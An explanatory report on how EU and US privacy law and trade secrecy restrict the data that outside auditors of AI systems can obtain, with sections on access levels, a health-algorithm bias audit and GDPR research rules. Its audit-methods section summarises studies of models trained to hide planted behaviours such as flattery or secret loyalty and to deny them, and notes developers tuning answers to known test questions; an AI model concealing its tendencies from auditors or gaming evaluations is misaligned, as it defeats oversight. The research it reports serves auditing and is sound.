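# Privacy law limits on the data access auditors need to oversee AI systems

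## What auditors need to see in an AI system

An AI audit is a systematic check of whether an AI system obeys a law, meets an industry standard or performs as its developer claims. Developers audit their own systems, but regulators, customers and the public often want someone else to do it. An external auditor can be anyone outside the developer: a regulator, a hired evaluator, an academic, a journalist or a civil society group. Much of the information these auditors want is either about people, and protected by privacy law, or kept secret by the developer for commercial reasons. How much they can learn about a system therefore depends partly on those protections and on the lawful ways around them.

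### Who the auditors are and what they ask

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort outside auditors by who engages them. Some are hired by the audited company under a contract that sets the scope of the audit. Regulators, journalists and non-profits are not hired by the company and sometimes work without its knowledge. Their access varies accordingly. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, regulators may review documentation, logs and sometimes a model's internals, trusted evaluators get a partial view, and academics and civil society groups usually have only the access any user has.

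Auditors commonly ask whether a system is biased against some group, whether it was trained on data the developer had no right to use, such as private medical records, and what harm it does once people rely on it. Evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models also ask whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies that ordinary use does not bring out. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot settle what harm a system will do, because users change their behaviour in response to it, put it to new uses and feed it data unlike its training data. To find out what happened after release, auditors need interaction logs, the stored records of what users sent to a model and what it answered or did.

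Even with good data, people can disagree about whether an AI system is fair. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in US criminal courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false alarm rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same risk regardless of race. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness.

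### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for what an auditor can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits and added the term "outside-the-box" access.

An auditor with black-box access can only query a system and see its outputs. One dangerous or discriminatory answer is enough to prove that a fault exists, but the auditor cannot prove that a fault is absent, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the choice of queries affects the result. The auditor also cannot distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effect of a filter that blocks bad answers. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions helps little, because language models'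 explanations tend not to match how they reached those decisions, as Casper and colleagues note.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). The auditor can then calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, whereas a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adjust its answers to flatter its users' politics. Transcripts can supply only examples for or against this. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does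 not tailor its answers in this way. These methods are imperfect and still developing. Auditors can also have intermediate forms of access. Grey-box access reveals some internal values, and what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any analysis through an interface without being able to copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a system was built and is used: training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes logs. An auditor who has all of a model's weights but not its training data cannot directly check what went into the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that earlier users had overlooked. Documents and data show where a fault may have come from, which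 queries do not, but they don't show how the finished system behaves.

### How much access is enough

Cen and Alur argue for black-box audits on the grounds that the same training data, and even the same training procedure, can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so only the finished model yields firm evidence about the system. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Such access also lowers the risk to trade secrets and privacy, because it exposes neither code nor training data. Auditors can use the same test on different systems and try out situations that have not yet arisen.

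Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. They accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they would add other access where an audit needs it. But they doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training process.

To decide how much more is needed, they treat an audit as a statistical test. Write *f* for the system and *g* for the requirement, scaled so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For equal selection rates between two groups,

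*g*(*f*) = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2]| − η,

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system selects person *x* and 0 if it does not, E is the average, and η is the largest gap allowed. If the auditor must presume compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, a developer gains nothing by handing over data, because thin evidence leaves the presumption standing. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the developer has a reason to open its files. The burden of proof can thus affect access as much as a formal right to see data does.

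The formula also shows a limit of black-box testing. Selection rates depend only on the system's outputs and each person's group. To check a requirement that depends on something else, such as how ill a patient really was, auditors need data they can't get by querying the system.

Experiments since then have given the black-box side some support. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised the figure to between 51.6% and 58.0%, ahead of every tool that read or altered the models' internals. However, these three tools need more access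 than a public chat window offers. They let the agent write the start of the model's answer, or feed it text outside the chat format, while a second model supplies prompts in bulk. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and largely disappeared in models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

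Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason not to judge white-box tools by such results alone. Planting a behaviour can damage a model, and the damage affects what the tools find. In 19 test models from another collection, a technique that decodes a model's provisional predictions from its inner layers worked better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A similar pattern appeared in models in which they had planted clinical biases, such as a lean towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. Experiments of this kind also concern only how a model behaves, so they cannot be used to find out whose data the developer used or who was harmed.

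In practice, most external auditors have had only the minimum access. Brundage and colleagues, who reviewed the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators of leading models had only black-box access and rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, but companies often decline to promise that they won't train on them, which could spoil the tests for later use. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' need for privacy has had too little attention.

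The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels of access. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. The highest is white-box access with comprehensive information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

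Developers began to offer auditors more access in the autumn of 2026. In September more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. In December Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Such access still depends on terms agreed with the developer, and the closer it comes to an employee's, the more likely evaluators are to come across files about identifiable people.

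### A worked example: who gets extra care

Most of this debate concerns access to the model, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit that depended on patients' records. It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to produce a risk score for the next. In the health system studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's doctor for a decision.

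Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital and had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished the analysis. They had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, the claims data used to compute the scores, and records of each patient's later costs, diagnoses and test results. They also knew what quantity the algorithm predicted.

The algorithm looks harmless to an auditor who sees only its scores and the patients' race. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients the algorithm marked automatically. A comparison of selection rates, which New York City requires for hiring software, would have shown no disadvantage to Black patients.

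Auditors who also had cost data would still not find the fault, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs in the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore fair by the standard that the developer of COMPAS invoked.

The medical records changed the picture. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In the notation of the study, a score *R* is free of this kind of bias if

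E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black],

which means that patients with equal scores have equal average outcomes *Y*. With cost as *Y* the equation roughly held; with illness as *Y* it failed. The maker had built the algorithm to predict medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions generated $1,801 less in costs a year, which the authors attribute to barriers to care and to unequal treatment within it. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill they were.

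Measuring this problem required individual records that linked score, race and later health. An auditor who knew that the algorithm predicted cost might have suspected the problem, but neither queries alone nor the model's weights could have shown it.

A simulation estimated the effect by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those marked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, though a working replacement would probably move the share less. In new algorithms trained on the study's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. The original algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new target that combined health with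 cost then cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The records are protected health information, so other researchers cannot simply download them and check the work. The published code therefore comes with a synthetic dataset in place of the real one.

### Which law restricts which data

The US law behind that restriction is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It limits how health care providers, insurers and their contractors may use and share identifiable health data, though it allows some use and sharing for research. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That definition is not always easy to apply to training data or to a model. Trade secrecy protects information that has commercial value because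 it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Bias audits face the GDPR's strictest rules because they require data on ethnicity, health or other specially protected characteristics. Auditors cannot always estimate these characteristics instead. Cen and Alur explain that New York's rules for hiring software bar the use of inferred race and sex, so applicants who did not state one of these are left out of the analysis for it.

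| Audit question | Data the auditor needs | Law that restricts access |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system biased? | Individual records that link inputs, scores, later outcomes and group membership | GDPR, most strictly for health and ethnicity; HIPAA for US patient records |
| Did the developer train it on data it had no right to use? | Training data and records of their origin | Trade secrecy; GDPR for personal data; HIPAA for US patient records |
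| What harm does it do in real use? | Interaction logs, incident reports and outcomes for the people affected | GDPR; HIPAA where US health providers or insurers hold the records; trade secrecy |
| Does the model have hidden abilities or tendencies? | Queries, weights, activations and permission to fine-tune | Mainly trade secrecy; GDPR if the model itself contains personal data |

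## When training data, models and chat logs count as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. A developer can share anonymous records with an auditor without a legal basis under the GDPR, and the auditor has no duties under it to the people behind those records. If the records are personal data, both the developer and the auditor take on duties that can slow or stop the audit. With AI systems, it is often hard to tell whether the data an auditor requests is personal, because training sets, trained models and chat logs contain information about people in different ways.

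### The test for personal data

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information about a person is personal data only if that person is identified or identifiable. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time involved and the technology available (Recital 26, part of the law's preamble).

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has been updating its predecessor the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 guidance on anonymous data. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) set up a team to finish the update by the summer. On 7 July the Board adopted a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026). The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the details may still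 change.

Under the draft, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record is about the patient. A car's service record also relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to measure the mechanic's productivity. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently, which does not require a name. In the EDPB's example, an advertising company receives browsing histories labelled with codes derived from each visitor's device. The company never learns the visitors' names, but it can recognise them and choose adverts for them, so it holds personal data.

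Data count as anonymous if the chance of identifying someone from them is insignificant. The EU's Court of Justice disregards ways of identifying people that are impossible in practice, take disproportionate effort or break the law. The EDPB does not extend this to ways that only breach a contract, so an auditor's signed promise not to look for names can support technical safeguards but cannot by itself make data anonymous. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, so data that are anonymous now may not stay that way.

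Replacing names with codes usually produces pseudonymised data, because anyone who has the key linking codes to names can reverse it. Data are anonymous only if no one who might get hold of them can reasonably identify anyone, with a key or by any other route. The EDPB proposes three criteria for checking this:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
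- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to deduce something specific and meaningful about an individual.

Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to examine them further.

### Scraped training sets

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text by scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Hacker writes in *AI in EU Law* (2026) that this text typically includes substantial amounts of personal information. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, says in its guidance *AI system development* (2026) that training sets "sometimes" contain data on real people.

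The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. The GDPR therefore covers all of a large scrape that mixes personal and anonymous data, unless the developer handles the two parts separately. Deleting names would not make the scrape anonymous, because much of the text is still online. An auditor can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the page it came from, often with the writer's name on it.

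Some of the data will also fall under the GDPR's stricter rules for special categories of personal data. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice held that these rules apply whenever the processing allows someone to learn, for example, a person's health or religion, even if only by inference. Hacker concludes that large training sets will typically include such data. The Court applies the stricter rules to an entire mixed data set if the holder cannot process the sensitive data separately.

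Auditors can avoid receiving much of this personal data by asking for totals, such as the number of pages taken from each website. The European Data Protection Board considers aggregate figures harder to trace to individuals, though not always safe. Totals could show that a developer had scraped a patient forum, but not whose posts it copied or whether it removed the diagnoses.

### Trained models

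A language model consists of numerical weights, so it is less obvious that it contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the weights do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people. On this view, a finished model is anonymous, although users' prompts and the model's answers may still contain personal data. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) contrasts this view with the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024.

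In the opinion, the EDPB told authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is a negligible risk that someone extracts that data, including by probabilistic methods, and a negligible risk that a user's query brings it out, on purpose or by accident. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that authorities should assess the likelihood of extraction in light of the 2014 guidance, which the EDPB's new draft updates.

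The disagreement matters because models can memorise training text, learning a passage so closely that they can repeat it. Hacker discusses two 2025 cases in which courts differed on whether a model contains copies of its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and treated the lyrics as copied inside the models. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights did not store copies of the photographs it was trained on.

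Both cases concerned copyright. Well-known lyrics appear on many web pages, which makes them easier to memorise than a private person's address that appears once. The Munich ruling supports the EDPB's refusal to presume that models are anonymous, but it is poor evidence of how many people's data a given model could reveal. The CNIL nonetheless advises developers to take measures against memorisation, and the EDPB's 2026 draft mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models. Hacker doubts that developers can prevent memorisation perfectly, and considers it nearly infeasible to remove protected content from a model's weights afterwards.

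A correct answer about a person does not prove memorisation, because the model may have guessed from general patterns. The EDPB's draft describes a way to tell the difference. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without one person's records, and *A* the process that turns the data into the thing under test. The tester compares what someone can infer about that person from

*A*(*D*) and *A*(*D′*).

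If an inference about a person works equally well whether or not the algorithm was run on their records, it rests on knowledge of the population at large and does not make the algorithm's output personal data. If it works only when their records are included, it depends on those records. For a language model, this test would mean repeating the training run for each person, which no developer is likely to do. An auditor who has the training data can at least search it for the inferred statement. As with other faults, an auditor with only black-box access can prove that a model reveals a phone number, but not that it contains no phone numbers.

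Whether a model is anonymous also affects white-box audits. The developer can hand over an anonymous model's weights without applying the GDPR, but handing over any other model's weights means handing over personal data.

### Interaction logs

Interaction logs are more clearly personal data, at least while the developer holds them, because the developer can usually connect a conversation to an account. What users write also relates to them. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) the Court of Justice held that comments related to the people who had submitted them because they reflected those people's personal opinions. A prompt in which a user argues about politics would seem to relate to the user for the same reason. Users also write about colleagues, patients and relatives, who may not know that they appear in a log.

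Even if the developer replaces account names with codes, the text of a chat can still identify people. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a CV will often paste in a name and an employer. The more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, even without names. The EDPB gives the example of location data from a mobile app, which shows where the user sleeps and works even with no name attached. A year of conversations under one code could reveal just as much.

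### What an auditor receives when the logs are coded

*EDPS v SRB* also dealt with coded data held by someone who lacks the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* recounts, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back, and sent comments to a third party. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had failed in its duty to tell people about this recipient. The Court of Justice of the EU gave judgment in *Case C-413/23 P* on 4 September 2025.

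The Court held that the same pseudonymised file can be personal data for the sender, who has the key, and anonymous for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. Chiara (2025) analyses the judgment in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the Court's reasoning to the GDPR.

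Whether coded logs are personal data for an auditor depends largely on who decides why and how they are used. If a developer hires a firm to analyse logs on its behalf, and determines the purpose and means of the work, the firm is a processor. The EDPB then judges identifiability from the developer's side. Because the developer has the key to the codes, the logs are personal data for the firm too, even if the firm never sees the key. The EDPB treats independent researchers differently. In its example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an institute that chooses its own purposes and methods. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

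Even for an independent academic, the logs remain personal data if the text itself identifies users, if the academic could easily hire someone able to identify them, or if the academic is likely to pass the logs to such a person. In *OC v Commission*, an earlier case about a press release, the Court took account of what investigative journalists could work out, and an auditor who publishes excerpts of a conversation has to expect readers with the same skills.

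If someone has a legal way to obtain the identifying information, the EDPB also counts this as a means reasonably likely to be used. A regulator that can demand the information would therefore hold personal data, while the same file might be anonymous in the hands of a researcher without that power.

The developer still has the key, so it must treat its logs as personal data. The Court held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. DeBandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of 'personal data'* likewise explains that the duty remains even if the data are not personal for the recipient. If a developer thinks of an audit only after collecting the logs, its privacy notice may not have mentioned auditors.

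According to the EDPB, the developer also needs a legal ground for anonymising the logs, and an exception to the ban on processing special categories of data if the logs contain any. It should document the process and test the result, and it should not call the logs "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus (COM(2025) 837), a package of amendments. Under the amended Article 4(1), information would not have been personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data falls outside the GDPR.

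The proposal went further than the Court on one point. Under the proposal, information would not have become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify people from it. The EDPB reads *EDPS v SRB* to mean that the data is personal for the sender too if a transfer to such a recipient is reasonably likely.

Supporters of the new definition want the law to depend on what the data holder can realistically do to identify people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) opposes leaving the scope of the law solely to the body that enforces it. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven member states, argued in March that dropping the definition would undermine the aim of simplifying the rules. The definition would have given an independent researcher with coded logs a rule in the statute and reduced the need to work out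 what every later recipient might know.

The EDPB and EDPS replied in a joint opinion that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that the two bodies thought the negative wording would probably increase legal uncertainty. They also thought the Commission should not decide by implementing act which pseudonymised data fall outside the law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal of the new definition from the member states' draft, because the definition would have affected a core element of the GDPR.

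For AI audits, the objections to the narrower definition seem stronger. Auditors would gain little from it, since the Court already accepts that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient, and the developer would keep its own duties. But a company that trained a model on coded records it could not trace to individuals would have no duties to those people under the GDPR, and a data protection authority could lose its legal grounds for inspecting that training.

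Member states removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026. On 21 October they announced that they had agreed a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position also includes new wording on pseudonymisation. A Council working paper had proposed moving parts of recitals 26 and 28 into the articles of the GDPR and requiring the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. The European Parliament discussed a first draft report in July but had not agreed its own position by late October, and final negotiations cannot begin until it does.

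## What the GDPR requires before data can be shared with an auditor

Suppose a university team in the EU wants to know how a chatbot responds to users who talk about harming themselves. It asks the developer for a year of these conversations, with account names replaced by codes. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the logs could be anonymous for the team, but people in distress often mention names, places and events, so the team should assume it will receive personal data.

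The GDPR sets conditions for handing over the logs and for receiving and studying them, but it does not require the developer to share them. The developer and the team are probably both controllers, meaning each decides why and how it uses the data. Each therefore has to check and document that it meets the conditions, and a data protection authority or a court can later disagree.

### Whether the project is scientific research

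Several conditions are easier to meet for scientific research, provided the controller adopts the safeguards required by Article 89, such as replacing names with codes. The GDPR does not define scientific research. The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted in draft on 15 April 2026. The consultation ran until 25 June, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. According to Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), the final text will be the Board's authoritative interpretation.

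The draft lists six factors:

1. The researchers work methodically, for example from a research plan.
2. They follow the ethical standards of their field.
3. They aim for verifiable results, open their methods and data to criticism, and share what they find, with allowance for trade secrets.
4. They are qualified, and free to choose their questions and methods and to publish.
5. They aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if they also have a commercial aim.
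6. The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

The EDPB presumes that a project meeting all six factors is scientific research. If some are missing, the controller has to justify calling it research, which gets harder with each one that is missing.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up that develops generative AI applies to a foundation for money to study bias in such systems. The foundation requires established scientific methods, ethical review and public results, but leaves the choice of method to the researchers. The start-up forms a joint group with a university faculty, the university's ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as scientific research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. However, the start-up helps to plan this study, whereas many auditors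 want data from a developer that would rather not be studied.

The team studying self-harm should qualify if it has a research plan, ethical approval and the freedom to publish. If the developer insisted on approving the paper's conclusions, the project would no longer meet the fourth factor.

### The legal basis and the original purpose

Article 6 requires both the developer sharing the data and the auditor receiving it to have a legal basis. A public university will usually rely on a task in the public interest, which must be assigned to it by EU or national law. The EDPB cites Sweden's higher education law and Finland's data protection act as examples of such laws. A private developer seldom has a law like this and will probably rely on legitimate interest instead. That interest can be a third party's, so the developer can invoke the university's interest in doing the research.

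The EDPB completed its general guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), in November. The guidelines set three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. There must be no equally effective way to serve it that is less intrusive. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

The request could fail on the second condition if the team could learn as much by sending the chatbot test prompts. Test prompts would show only how the chatbot answers invented users, so the team should build its request around questions that require real conversations, such as how users describe their distress or what they write after a bad answer.

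On the third condition, the draft research guidelines let a controller "often attribute significant weight" to research. Users' expectations count against sharing, because users probably did not imagine a university reading what they wrote in a crisis. Safeguards help the developer's case only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. If the remaining risks outweigh the interest, the developer cannot use this basis.

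The controller could instead ask users for consent. The EDPB accepts consent to a broad area of research when the exact projects are not yet known. But it tells controllers not to rely on consent from patients whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it, and the same concern applies to some users in a mental health crisis. Users who agree may also differ from those who refuse or never reply, which would bias the results.

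The developer must also consider why it collected the conversations, which was presumably to run the chatbot. Before using data for a new purpose, a controller normally has to compare that purpose with the original one under Article 6(4), considering how sensitive the data is and how the new use is likely to affect people. Under Article 5(1)(b), however, research is presumed to be compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB applies this presumption when one controller gives data to another for research, so neither the developer nor the team has to make the comparison.

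Even when the presumption applies, the developer still needs a legal basis for sharing the chats. If it collected them under legitimate interest, it can often rely on that basis again, but if it relied on users' consent, it may need to ask them again. The presumption also does not cover later uses outside research, so the team would have to make the full comparison before passing the logs to lawyers suing the developer.

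### Health data

The request is most likely to fail under Article 9. Conversations about self-harm reveal information about users' mental health, and Article 9 bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The developer needs an exception to disclose the logs, and the team needs one to study them.

Two of the three routes the EDPB discusses for researchers are explicit consent, which has the difficulties already described, and the use of data that people have "manifestly" made public. The second route requires a clear act by someone who meant the general public to see the data. A private chat does not qualify, but a transcript that the user posted on an open forum might.

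The remaining route is an EU or national law that permits the research and protects the people concerned. The same request could therefore succeed in one member state and fail in another, and member states may add conditions for health data. The EDPB's draft does not cover these national laws. In its reply to the consultation, CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, complained of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation". If no such law applies and users have not given explicit consent, the developer has to withhold the identifiable logs, however good the research is.

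### How much to hand over, and for how long

The team may receive only the data it needs. According to the EDPB, researchers should use anonymous data if that is enough and pseudonymised data if it isn't. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. To find out how often the chatbot gave a helpline number, the team needs only totals, which the developer can calculate. But it needs whole conversations, with each user's linked by a code, to find out whether the replies made users worse over several weeks. The developer might allow access to these conversations only in a secure system from which the team cannot download the text.

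Someone also has to find the relevant conversations. The EDPB accepts that searching, filtering and pseudonymising data for a research project can count as part of the research. But if the developer designs the filter, the developer determines what the team can discover. A search for "suicide" would miss users who only hint at it, so the team should ask how the filter works and test it on a sample. Large-scale use of health data requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them.

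Under Article 14, a controller that gets people's data from a third party must normally tell them within a month who is using it. An audit team can avoid contacting users individually if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. A team with coded logs and no contact details has a good case for this exception, but it should publish a notice instead.

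The developer is in a different position because it collected the chats directly from users. Article 13 requires it to tell them before it uses their data for a new purpose, and has no equivalent exception for research. Training data scraped from the web fall under Article 14. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, accepts that telling each person may be impossible or disproportionate. A developer may therefore have to do less to inform people whose posts it scraped than to inform its own users.

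The developer may have deleted the logs by the time the audit team asks for them. The GDPR lets controllers keep data longer for research but does not require them to. The EDPB expects a controller that keeps data for future projects to name at least the area of research. A developer that deletes chats after a month may be complying with the GDPR, but auditors then cannot use those chats to investigate earlier harm. The audit team may keep the logs it receives for as long as others need them to verify its results.

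Users may ask the team to erase their data during the study. The team can refuse only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one user's data would rarely do this in a study of thousands, but it might if that user were one of only ten severe cases. Users can also object to the research, though the team may reject an objection if its work is necessary for a task in the public interest.

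### Who is responsible, and transfers abroad

If the developer hires the audit team as its processor, the team acts under the developer's legal basis. This is simpler, but it gives the developer control of the audit. If the developer and the team plan the study together, they may be joint controllers and must agree who answers users' requests. The EDPB wants the parties to assess and document these roles. If the team in fact chose its own questions, it would be a controller even if the contract calls it a processor, and it would need its own legal basis and its own exception under Article 9.

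The GDPR also restricts sending logs to a team outside the EU, and its research provisions do not lift these restrictions. The developer can send the logs if the European Commission has decided that the team's country protects personal data adequately. Otherwise, the developer usually needs to use the Commission's standard contract clauses and check that local laws, such as those giving the government surveillance powers, do not undermine them. Letting the team view the logs remotely from abroad generally counts as a transfer too.

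### Who qualifies as a researcher

The EDPB's factors concern how people work, so whether an auditor qualifies is not decided by whether it is a company or a university. Some kinds of auditor will still find the factors much easier to meet than others.

| Auditor | Factors usually met | Factors in doubt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | All six | Independence, if the developer can veto publication | Research |
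| Commercial audit firm | Method; qualified staff | Ethical review; publication; freedom from the client; aim; new knowledge | Usually not research if the report is confidential |
| Campaign group | Publication; public benefit | Qualifications; ethical review; independence from its own views | Research if it hires or is supervised by qualified researchers and follows a protocol |
| Journalist | Publication; public benefit | Scientific method; qualifications; data open to checking | Usually not research, but Article 85 may apply |

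An audit firm hired by the developer can work as a processor, so it loses little if its work falls outside the GDPR's research provisions. An independent auditor in that position loses the presumption that its use of the data is compatible with the original purpose, the longer storage period, the research exception to erasure, and the extra weight research receives under legitimate interest. It also loses the Article 9 exception for research, and without that it probably could not receive the self-harm logs, because few other exceptions would fit.

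Campaign groups have a particular problem with independence. The EDPB wants researchers to be independent even of their own prejudices, and a group that campaigns against chatbots for teenagers has a stated view. But in its draft, the EDPB also asks researchers to be open about their values, which implies that holding values does not in itself disqualify them. To support its claim to independence, a group could publish its method in advance and submit the project to an outside ethics board. These steps cost money, and a developer that wants to refuse access can still dispute that the group is independent.

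Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism and academic expression from much of the GDPR where this is necessary. The exemptions vary by country and mainly protect what journalists do with data they already have, such as chats that users have sent them. They give journalists no right to a developer's logs, and a developer that shared its logs would still have to justify the disclosure, including under Article 9.

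### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

Article 9 also restricts bias audits, since these need data on ethnicity and other specially protected characteristics. The EU's AI Act originally let providers (the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market) use such data, if strictly necessary, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the package that would amend the GDPR, widened this permission and has been in force since 27 July. The IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes an extended legal basis for using sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* stresses that the permission, now in Article 4a of the AI Act, applies only exceptionally. It now extends to providers of AI systems and models generally,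 and to deployers, the organisations that use them. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from this article and one other.

During the negotiations, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to limit the exception clearly and allow it only where strictly necessary, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) concludes that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

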